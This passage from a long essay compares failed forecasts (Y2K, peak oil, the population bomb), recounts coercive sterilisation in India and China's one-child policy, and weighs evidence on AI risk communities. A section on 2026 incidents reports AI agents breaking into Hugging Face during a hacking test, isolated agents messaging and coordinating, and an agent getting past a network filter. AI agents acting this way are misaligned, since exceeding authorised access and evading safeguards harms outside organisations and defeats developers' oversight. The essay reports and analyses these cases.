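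By May he had published "A Y2K Postmortem", an essay in which he wrote, "I was wrong about Y2K." According to *Y2K Worrywarts Look Back* (2000), he had predicted a year of technological disruption followed by a decade of depression. He still thought he had been right about the potential size of the problem, but said he had underestimated what industry could do.

Yourdon's admission left open which part of his reasoning had failed. eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* credits him with popularising the idea that many small risks added up because computer systems depended on one another. If twenty systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one will fail is

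1 − 0.9^20 = 88 per cent

Individual failures could cause a depression only if they also brought down other systems before anyone could repair them or work around them. The quiet night in countries that had made few repairs suggests that Yourdon overestimated how far failures would spread. He may also have overestimated the individual risks.

By the end of June, Yourdon sounded more cheerful. In *Year 2000 Postmortem* (2000), he thought it was "safe to declare victory" after six quiet months. He was writing for Cutter Consortium, an advisory firm he had co-founded, and his readers included managers who had spent years on repairs. Calling the result a victory implied that their work had averted the disaster. Donella Meadows had rejected that explanation in January, writing that it lost all credibility as midnight passed through Asia and Russia without a collapse.

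Peter de Jager had less to explain, because his 1993 article had warned that a faulty way of storing dates would cost billions of dollars, and it did. His warning did not depend on power cuts on 1 January. He told Columbia Engineering that people had laughed at him until they realised he was right.

Gary North left his Y2K pages online, and eWeek gave him some credit for it. Anyone could still read his forecasts years later, which many failed forecasters don't allow, but keeping them online is not the same as explaining the error or apologizing for it.

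Yourdon's record suggests that admitting an error does not necessarily make a forecaster more cautious. Norvig recalls that in 1997 Yourdon published a book reversing his own prediction that programming work would leave the United States. By March 1998 Yourdon was predicting that the government would fail.

### Festinger's claim and the people who wrote nothing

These writings give some support to the first half of Festinger's claim, that committed people keep their beliefs. Ehrlich still expected population growth to end badly, and Greer still expected industrial civilisation to decline. Kelly would probably not count these cases as support, since both men kept a general belief while giving up or changing a specific forecast. Unlike Martin's group, people who believed that oil is finite and that growing consumption damages the environment could keep those beliefs without ignoring any evidence,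 because both are true.

The forecasters' later writings offer little support for the second half of Festinger's prediction, that believers recruit harder after a failure. Ehrlich campaigned all his life, but he was already on television constantly before his dates passed. Summers and Staniford stopped trying to reach a large audience through The Oil Drum and wrote on their own sites. Yourdon went back to advising managers. Greer came closest when he proposed in 2016 to rebuild the peak oil movement under a new name, with supporters from both political parties. But he proposed this because the old movement had collapsed, which Festinger would not have expected.

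Published explanations also give a misleading picture of how most believers reacted. Kelly found a similar problem in research on religious groups, where scholars notice the groups that survive a failed prophecy more easily than those that disappear. One influential review named five survivors, but Kelly reports that two broke up immediately, a third lost many members, and nobody could verify what happened to a fourth.

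An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 800 of a movement's 1,000 followers stop believing its forecast and 200 still believe it. If 1 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second write about it, readers will find 8 essays by former believers and 20 by current ones. Believers will have written more than 70 per cent of the essays, although they make up only 20 per cent of the original followers.

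In *Remembering Y2K*, Cringely (2009) recalls presenting a television programme in October 1999 that suggested Y2K would be no big deal. Some viewers said he deserved to die, and a few suggested they might kill him themselves. None of them wrote to him the following January, when he turned out to be right. They may have changed their minds, felt embarrassed or moved on.

People may stop writing about a forecast for reasons other than losing faith in it. Big Gav noted that none of the peak oil blogs he remembered from 2004 was still publishing in 2013, but neither were any of his favourite 2004 blogs on other subjects. He had gradually stopped writing for The Oil Drum himself. In that time he had changed jobs, moved house twice, divorced and had children, and after more than five years he was tired of the subject.

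## Case histories of coercive population control

People who prepared for peak oil or Y2K mostly risked their own money, careers and marriages. Population forecasters, by contrast, wanted governments to act, and some doubted persuasion would be enough. In the 1970s and 1980s the governments of India and China pressed or forced millions of people to accept sterilisation or abortion, and critics hold the forecasters partly responsible.

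### From emergency to compulsion

Ehrlich wrote in the prologue to *The Population Bomb* that the United States needed population control at home, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Some of his colleagues talked of adding temporary sterilants to water supplies or staple foods, with the government rationing the antidote. He thought this impractical, because no such drug existed and society would probably dissolve before it accepted one. He still wanted a new federal department to fund research that might lead to mass sterilising agents. In the meantime he favoured adding $600 to a family's taxable income for each of the first two children and $1,200 for each later one, so parents with ten children and an income of $25,000 would pay tax on $35,800.

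Ehrlich proposed harsher treatment for poor countries. On food aid, he saw "no rational choice except to adopt some form of the Paddocks' strategy", which might have ended food aid to India. He also endorsed a proposal by Sripati Chandrasekhar, India's family planning minister, to sterilise every Indian man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and should have sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors, and he called this "coercion in a good cause".

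The biologist Garrett Hardin made a more general case in the same year in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). Herders who share a pasture ruin it because each gains by adding another animal while all of them share the damage, and Hardin thought parents were in a similar position. He called his remedy "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" and compared it to the law against bank robbery, which limits robbers' freedom in a way that "we neither deny nor regret". His argument requires that the people being coerced have agreed to the coercion. Indian villagers could not vote in American elections, so they could not have agreed to American conditions on their food.

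The argument for compulsion compares two harms. Let p be the chance of the disaster, d the harm it would do, e the share of that harm that compulsion would prevent beyond what voluntary programmes could, and c the harm done by compulsion itself. Compulsion is the lesser harm only if

p × e × d > c

Ehrlich treated the disaster as nearly certain and expected hundreds of millions of deaths, so almost any value of c could look small. The argument is weakest on e because, by his own account, crash programmes could not save those people and even drastic population control needed decades to work. Most of the people who would go hungry in 1975 were already alive in 1968, so forced sterilisation could do very little for them. It could do more to prevent later famines, but in that case governments would have had time to try voluntary methods and see whether the forecast was proving accurate.

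*Compulsory Sterilization in India*, an article in the Catholic magazine Commonweal, set out conditions that a compulsory programme should meet. For example, governments must already have tried other methods and failed, and officials must apply the programme fairly across castes and classes. According to the article, India had probably not given voluntary measures, including economic development, a fair chance, and having only two or three children did not make sense for many millions of Indians.

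### India's Emergency

India started a national family planning programme in the early 1950s, and it received more foreign aid than any other in Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *India*, when famine threatened the country in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson refused to send food until the government agreed to offer incentives for sterilisation. The World Bank lent India $66 million for sterilisation between 1972 and 1980. People can refuse a payment for sterilisation, but hungry families are less free to do so than prosperous ones.

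In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and began to rule by decree. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, made sterilisation one of his main causes. The historian Matthew Connelly reports in *Fatal Misconception* (quoted in Econlib, 2008) that officials made sterilisation a condition for irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, rickshaw licences, medical care and promotions. They also gave sterilisation quotas to state employees, from senior officials to train conductors and policemen.

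*50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (The Week, 2025) quotes a worker who told the anthropologist Emma Tarlo, "I agreed because I had to save my job." It also includes the testimony of Amina Hasan, aged 83, who remembered men in her part of Aligarh hiding in fields and wells when officials came.

The best totals come from a commission of inquiry that the next government set up in May 1977 under J.C. Shah, a retired chief justice. India's Ministry of Home Affairs reproduced them in *Data on Sterilization* (2025), an answer to a question in parliament.

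| State or territory | Sterilisations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations, 1976–77 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209% |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 114% |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |
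| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |

Doctors sterilised about 10.8 million people in the two years. The differences between states suggest that local officials decided how hard to push. Kerala missed its target, while Delhi exceeded its own almost fivefold, and it is hard to believe that so many more Delhi residents suddenly wanted the operation.

The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, or about one for every 6,000 operations, and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. Both figures are probably too low, since they include only reported cases. The member of parliament had also asked whether the records separated voluntary from forced operations, but the ministry gave only combined totals, which don't show how many of the 10.8 million people sterilised had a real choice.

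Police also killed people who resisted. Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation* reports more than a dozen deaths in Old Delhi, where the authorities were demolishing slums at the same time, and more than 50 in Muzaffarnagar.

Indira Gandhi called an election in early 1977 and lost heavily. Sterilisation was probably one of the main reasons, although voters had others, including censorship and the jailing of her opponents.

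The campaign also damaged family planning. Live History India reports that voluntary sterilisations fell to about 500,000 under the new government, less than a fifth of the 1975–76 total. Later programmes concentrated on women. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* reports that in a 2015–16 national survey, 36 per cent relied on female sterilisation and 0.3 per cent on male sterilisation, although the operation is safer, cheaper and easier for men.

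### Song Jian and the one-child policy

China's government made birth limits compulsory before it had heard of the Club of Rome's computer model. From about 1970, under Mao Zedong, it ran a campaign with the slogan "later, longer, fewer", which required couples to marry later, wait at least four years between births and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes how local workers recorded women's menstrual cycles to detect unauthorised pregnancies early. The workers pressed women to have abortions and threatened to deny extra children the registration they needed for rations and school. The average number of births per woman fell from nearly six in 1970 to about 2.7 at the end of the decade.

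Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist, became involved in 1978. He was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, who had been Mao's trusted science adviser, according to the UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). That year Song attended a congress on automatic control in Helsinki. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, quoted in *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, described the congress as full of "messianic fervour about the potential of control science". A Dutch professor there told Song about *The Limits to Growth*, and he found both that book and *The Population Bomb* at the congress. Law & Liberty, summarising Greenhalgh's research, reports that he reproduced the books' tables, images and metaphors in China, without attribution, as the judgement of modern science. He apparently did not know that many Western scientists disputed the Club of Rome's findings,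 although the Sussex group had published its critique five years earlier.

A control engineer works out what commands will bring a system, such as a missile, to a chosen state. Song applied the same method to people. He could estimate how many Chinese there were at each age and how many would die each year, so he treated the birth rate as the control. China already had nearly a billion people, and his target was 700 million or less in about 2080. He calculated that to reach that target, women would soon have to average close to one child each.

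The target of 700 million people largely determined that result. If women have two children each, slightly below replacement, each generation is about 5 per cent smaller than the last, but if they have one, it is less than half the size. A country that must lose several hundred million people within a century therefore has to choose a figure close to one child per woman. Song's calculations of how to reach the target could not establish that China would be better off with that population.

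Scholars disagree about how much Song influenced the one-child policy. In a 2003 article, Greenhalgh argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, in particular the Club of Rome. Her later article, *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), adds that Song altered the Club's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuaded the leaders that his was the only solution. Whyte and colleagues give more weight to the leaders themselves, who were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song produced his projections. Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues wanted income per head to grow quickly so that they could catch up with China's neighbours and repair the party's reputation. Both accounts may be right. The leaders wanted a stricter limit than two or three children, and Song gave them a reason to think that the limit had to be one.

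In 1985 Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts published a study of an alternative to the one-child limit that combined two children per couple with later marriage. Whyte (2015), in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, describes a version with a minimum marriage age of 25, which would have kept the population under the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. He concludes that there was "absolutely no compelling justification" for the one-child limit. Even with the limit, the 2000 census counted about 1.27 billion people.

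After China's one-child policy began in 1980, officials used much more compulsion. Abortions rose from 7.9 million in 1979 to 14.4 million in 1983, when doctors also carried out 20.7 million sterilisations. The government then let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. It kept the one-child limit for other couples, with some exceptions, until 2015.

### Counting the births prevented

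Chinese officials have often claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births, and many foreign commentators have repeated the number. In 2014 The Economist ranked the policy fourth among measures that had slowed global warming, using an official estimate of the emissions avoided.

Whyte and colleagues traced the figure of 400 million to a study for China's birth planning commission in the late 1990s. The researchers fitted a straight line to the country's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998, assuming that only the birth limits could have changed the trend. The gap between this line and the actual rates added up to 338 million births. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which gave the one-child policy credit for births that the earlier campaign had prevented.

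For a fairer comparison, Whyte and colleagues took 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory programme.

| Births per thousand people | 1970 | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, straight-line projection | 33.4 (actual) | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| Average of 16 other countries | 35.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 |

China's official birth rate in 1998 was about 15.6 per 1,000 people. Replacing the straight line with the average of the other countries therefore removes half of the supposed effect for that year, but the other half still amounts to almost 8 million births.

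Whyte and colleagues attribute much of this remaining gap to economic growth, because China grew richer much faster than the comparison countries, and people who move to cities and stay longer in education tend to have fewer children. They also note that at least 70 per cent of the fall in fertility since 1970 happened before the one-child policy began. Fertility then fluctuated for most of the 1980s, partly because a new marriage law made it easier to marry young, and according to Whyte it was higher in 1990 than in 1980. South Korea and other neighbours reached similarly low levels through economic growth and voluntary programmes.

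This is convincing evidence that the one-child policy did not by itself prevent 400 million births. It does not show that compulsion as a whole had little effect, since Whyte and colleagues think compulsion played the dominant part in the steep fall in fertility in the 1970s. A larger total would not prove that the policy did good either, because preventing births is a benefit only if those people would have made life worse for everyone else.

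### Who was responsible

Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work on population encouraged both India's mass sterilisations and China's one-child policy. The evidence is weak for India and somewhat stronger for China.

Almost everything that led to the Emergency campaign in India predated *The Population Bomb*. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* reports that Connelly traces the effort to limit Indian families back several decades and describes it as a global project. The American birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger founded the International Planned Parenthood Federation in 1952, and 1619 Education reports that the federation funded Indian organisations that influenced policy. Johnson's government regarded population growth as a threat to trade and national security, and had put conditions on food aid three years before the book appeared. Ehrlich supported the plan to sterilise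 fathers of three, but an Indian minister had proposed it.

Indira Gandhi also had her own reasons for the sterilisation campaign. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, a study of the Shah Commission's archive, argues that her government saw family planning as a technical solution to poverty. By 1975 the famine argument had lost much of its force because the Green Revolution had raised India's harvests. The New York Sun's *Birth Control* reports that the World Bank nonetheless pressed India to sharply increase sterilisations and that its president, Robert McNamara, more or less applauded the result. Lenders who feared population growth had far more influence over India than Paul Ehrlich did.

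Greenhalgh documents how Western forecasts came to shape Chinese government policy, but their influence explains only part of what happened. Song's projections may well explain why the government set the limit at one child and imposed it so hastily. They can't explain the compulsion itself, which had begun eight years before he went to Helsinki. Meadows and colleagues had not asked for such a strict limit, because their simulated world avoided collapse with an average of two children per family. Song chose the much lower target and, by Greenhalgh's account, sidelined social and political questions.

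Ehrlich is responsible for having recommended compulsion, whether or not any official acted on his advice. *The Limits to Growth* bears less responsibility, since Song adapted it without consultation. The bomb metaphor may also have had a more diffuse influence. The economist Amartya Sen argued in The New York Review of Books that the image of a bomb about to go off leads people to look for emergency solutions, which treat poor families as "impulsive and uncontrolled sources of great social harm" rather than as allies with a problem to solve. This seems plausible, but nobody can measure how much a metaphor changed the decisions of ministers and lenders.

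People could accept the forecast without supporting compulsion. Zero Population Growth campaigned for voluntary limits, and Greenhalgh and Bongaarts took China's population target as given but looked for a gentler way to reach it. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* reports that Indians later chose smaller families as the country developed, which supports the case for voluntary change. But abuses continued after 1977. Outlook India reports more than 700 deaths linked to sterilisation between 2009 and 2012.

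### Irreversible measures and irreversible delay

In his last chapter Ehrlich considered what would follow if he was wrong. He modelled his argument on Pascal's wager, which holds that belief in God is the safe bet because a believer loses nothing if God does not exist. If the forecast was right, Ehrlich wrote, his programme would save the world, and if it was wrong, "people will still be better fed, better housed, and happier". He added that if a later generation wanted more people, it could easily produce them.

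The wager works for better farming and free contraception, which are useful even if no famine is coming. It fails for compulsory sterilisation because it ignores the harm to those sterilised, 1,774 of whom died, and to their families. Later generations might have more children, but that would not help a man whom officials had sterilised before he could marry and have his own. Even that recovery looks doubtful, since births in China have fallen steeply although the government has relaxed its limits and now urges couples to have more children. Whyte expects the country to suffer for decades from rapid ageing and a shortage of women, which has left millions of men unable to marry.

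Defenders of drastic action can reply that waiting also has irreversible effects. Deaths from starvation cannot be undone, and children born during a delay grow up and have children of their own, so a government that waits ten years for better evidence faces a larger problem with fewer choices. This argument is sound, and anyone who fears a catastrophe can make it, including people who make drastic proposals about AI. It is a good reason to act early, but governments can start with measures they can stop or reverse, such as plant breeding, clinics and schools for girls. Starting these early leaves more time to find out whether they are enough.

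If voluntary measures are not enough, some compulsion may be justified. Governments quarantine people during epidemics, but a quarantine ends, and doctors can soon tell whether the disease is spreading as they feared. Forced sterilisation is permanent, and the famine it was supposed to prevent lay years away. A government considering such a measure because of a forecast needs much better evidence than it would for a quarantine, and the people affected need a way to stop it if the forecast fails. Indian voters ended the sterilisation campaign at an election less than two years after the Emergency began, while Chinese couples, who had no such vote, lived under the one-child policy for 35 years.

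## Evidence on AI risk communities

People who fear advanced AI ask companies and governments to act on a forecast that nobody can yet check against an outcome. Their surveys, predictions and campaigns are recent and easy to find, but most of the figures come from people who volunteered information about themselves.

### Who belongs

Two community surveys come closest to a membership list. One is the regular survey of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good and has many members working on AI risk. In 2024, 2,078 people answered it. About 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent placed themselves left of centre, and their average age was 32. About 70 per cent of those who rated causes thought AI risk deserved top or near-top priority, roughly the same share as for global health and poverty. The other 30 per cent gave it lower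 priority, so not all effective altruists can be counted as people who fear AI.

The same problem is worse for LessWrong, the forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky helped found. In a survey of 279 readers at the end of 2024, 92 per cent said they were male at birth and more than half worked in or studied computing. Only 24 per cent called themselves members of the AI alignment community, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, while 29 per cent answered "sorta" and 47 per cent said no.

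The LessWrong survey had half as many respondents as a year earlier, though its organiser said he had publicised it less. The effective altruism survey had about 40 per cent fewer than in 2022. Its researchers could not match about three-quarters of the 2022 respondents to anyone who answered in 2024. Those people may have left the movement, skipped the survey or changed their email address.

Concern about AI also extends well beyond these communities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78 per cent of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the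 same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts knew least about such concepts, so the paper recommends explaining them better. But worried people also read more about what worries them, so their worry may have come first.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies are uneasy about the speed of development. But it lists only people who agreed with it, so it doesn't show what share of employees agree, and someone can want slower development without expecting human extinction.

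Two months later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He accused it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. An essay in Prospect criticised journalists for hardly asking what these claims were based on and for assuming that the people who build the technology know best. The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that the public needed many other kinds of expertise. She has a point, because the chance of extinction also depends on governments, infrastructure and how people respond, which AI researchers have no special training to predict. But company staff do know more than outsiders about how their models behave in training and how well the safeguards work.

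Field research is scarce. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described a close-knit network that had its own jargon, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had a large influence on policy for its size. They also saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike. A researcher would learn little from those settings about members' home lives or about protest groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

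### Careers, savings and children

The best survey evidence about how members live is about their careers. Among highly engaged effective altruists, 42 per cent said their main way of doing good was to work full time on a cause, compared with 12 per cent of the less engaged. Fifteen per cent of all respondents had chosen a career mainly to earn money they could give away. These figures show that members of the movement take careers very seriously, but they include people who work on malaria or farm animals, so they don't show how many people changed jobs because of AI.

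About one in eight LessWrong survey respondents had found a job or an employee through the community, and 9 per cent had been in a relationship with someone they met there. But 65 per cent had never attended one of its meetups. Only 19 per cent lived with roommates, half as many as lived with a partner or spouse, so living in a shared house full of AI researchers is not typical of the site's readers.

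Eighty-three per cent of the LessWrong respondents had no children. Thirty-nine per cent said they did not plan to have any, or any more, a third said they did, and the rest were uncertain. The survey had no question about whether AI had influenced them. Many male programmers of about 30 have no children yet, so detecting an effect would require comparing these readers with similar men who had never worried about AI.

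The evidence on savings is anecdotal. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he did not put money into a retirement account because he did not expect the world to be around. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares in the company had vested. Unlike Soares, he gave up money to act on his beliefs. Neither case shows what ordinary members do with their pay.

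The LessWrong survey had no questions about anxiety or depression either. One writer in the movement recalls that, after first becoming worried, they searched very hard for a group of experts who had checked that AI was safe, and found no such consensus. The story resembles some of the letters peakists wrote to Kathy McMahon, but nobody seems to have collected similar letters about AI. To measure the harm, a researcher would have to question people before they joined and again some years later, including those who had left.

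### Dates that moved both ways

Forecasts about AI concern either capability (what AI systems will be able to do and when) or catastrophe. People have revised their capability forecasts in both directions.

AI researchers as a group moved their forecast earlier. *AI Impacts Survey*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in 2016 they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and in 2023 it was 2047.

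In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research, which leads to machines far more capable than people within a few years. The project's forecasters later moved their median dates back, then brought them forward again in April 2026. They were always much less certain than the title suggests. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was a 10 per cent chance of such machines by 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165.

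Between 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting website Metaculus moved later, even though AI systems were improving quickly. The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions.

| Who gave the forecast | When | What they were forecasting | Median date |
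|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| LessWrong readers | 2024 | The "singularity" | 2040 |
| 59 leaders in existential risk | February 2026 | Machines can do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
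| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

Much of the spread in dates comes from differing definitions. The 59 leaders had to include manual work, and some said their dates would be up to three years earlier for jobs done on a computer. The Institute's experts had to imagine a system better than a top professional in every occupation that is mostly not physical. Their median date of 2050 also assumes that such a system arrives this century, which they gave an 80 per cent chance. That implies about a 40 per cent chance of arrival before 2050, so without that assumption their date for even odds would be later.

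The way pollsters report a forecast can mislead too. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement of its panel, presented some results as the chance of a scenario, when the panel had predicted what share of its members would choose that scenario. The two can be very different. If a reliable model predicts that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote, her chance of winning the election is well above 55 per cent. The Institute changed the wording after a reader pointed out the problem in a comment.

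Forecasts of AI capabilities can be scored once the date arrives. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey about that year. About half the questions concerned tests of skills useful in AI research, and the rest covered topics such as cyberattacks, company revenue and public opinion. The respondents were mostly junior, expected advanced AI fairly soon and thought the risk of catastrophe was high, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well sceptics would have done. The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that its typical expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress on such tests. Forecasters who expect slower progress may therefore have to predict earlier dates, although a system can do very well on a test long before it can do a whole job.

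One common score is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. Eighty LessWrong readers averaged 0.213 on about half a dozen questions set in 2023, on subjects that ranged from a new OpenAI model to share prices and the weight of a Mars rover. That is only slightly better than always saying 50 per cent. So few questions can't establish how well a community forecasts, but they give no reason to trust its members' dates more than other people's.

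### The chance of a catastrophe

The 59 leaders who gave dates in February 2026 also estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. All of them were attending a meeting on existential risk and had agreed to make their answers public. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, had given them essays by leading figures to read, and had then polled them. One organiser replied that many participants had thought about these questions long before.

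A broader group of forecasters disagreed far more in an earlier tournament. Even without the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers, experts and superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 anywhere from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

The February question also combined two outcomes that many people keep apart. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. In another survey, about 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. The distinction can change a headline figure a great deal. One safety researcher put the chance that AI takes over within ten years at about 35 per cent, and mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together those figures imply

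0.35 × 0.25 = 0.09

or about a 9 per cent chance of extinction. A newspaper could accurately report either number.

Waiting will do little to settle such estimates. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. If extinction occurs, nobody will be alive to compare the forecasts. If the decade passes safely, that result favours the second person by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because the first had given it a 90 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent.

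In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged for plausibility. They found bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. Their sample leaves out the blogs, books and forums where, as they acknowledge, most of the argument takes place. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in advance, but many arguments for the danger include intermediate claims that researchers can test now, such as the claim that AI systems will evade the limits their developers set.

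Critics often accuse the movement of having already raised false alarms. A writer who sympathises with it asked on X for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since failed, and received none that met the writer's standard. This was a very limited search, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the writer's followers were on the same side. Someone did reply that StopAI, a civil resistance group, had once said that every model above a fairly low threshold of computing power risked causing extinction, and had later removed the statement from its website. The writer could not verify this claim but found it believable.

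The better-known warnings are harder to score. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, expected machines smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give a date. He may be honest about what he doesn't know, but without a date, a year that passes without a catastrophe can't count against his warning.

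### AI agents acting without authorisation

In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, repeatedly did things nobody had authorised. In the most serious known case, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack in July when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

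These cases show that an agent can pursue an assigned goal by means its developer never approved, and that large numbers of agents can cooperate in doing so. They also show that a leading company can lose track of its own systems. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were taking tests that rewarded hacking, so a break-in was more likely than in ordinary office work. METR found no plan to harm people, and OpenAI contained the agents once it knew. To cause extinction, AI systems would also have to resist a determined effort to shut them down and find a way to kill people everywhere. None of these incidents tested whether they could.

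People who fear the worst can fairly reply that more capable agents would be harder to notice and contain, and that we can learn only from failures that do limited damage. How much the incidents should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected, so a sceptic who thought such behaviour impossible has more to reconsider than a researcher who had predicted it for years.

### Pauses, laws and force

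The incidents led companies to stop some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. The same month, Anthropic wrote that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after an agent got past a network filter. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in tests.

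The companies chose these pauses themselves and could end them at any time. The pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks when its own systems misbehave, but stopping for years because of a forecast, while rivals carry on, would be a much larger commitment. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

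Campaigners have also sought laws. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, helped to draft the Californian bill SB 1047. According to Bareis and colleagues, the bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies legally liable for harm. It partly concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The governor vetoed it in 2024. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in Prospect that writing rules around "a future fantasy" distracts governments from the technology they already have. His objection is stronger against rules that apply only to imagined machines than against safety tests and liability, which would also help against fraud or hacking.

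Leaders surveyed in February 2026 named advocacy and policy among the fields that most needed significantly more money and people. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. Most had evidently come to think that persuading institutions was the more neglected task.

Some proposals go much further. In Time magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was asking states to enforce an agreement, as they might enforce a weapons ban, not asking individuals to attack anyone. But an airstrike on a country that has not signed the agreement could start a war, and he accepted that risk because he was almost certain the alternative was extinction. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent could support inspections and a treaty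 and still find the airstrike indefensible.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with StopAI, Wired reported. StopAI, which describes itself as non-violent, said it had expelled him and had told the police it was worried about what he might do. But a group can expel only its own members, and most people who read that AI will kill everyone don't belong to any group.

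## Which parallels with AI risk hold

Several critics have compared warnings about AI with the population bomb, peak oil and other alarms. They make a serious case, but they explain why people believe such forecasts better than they show that the AI forecast is false.

### The critics' case

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay by James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington research institute, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. He recalls that the New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, and says an age of obesity came instead. He thinks decades of films about nuclear war left people expecting science to end in catastrophe, and that commentators and companies have learned to profit from that fear.

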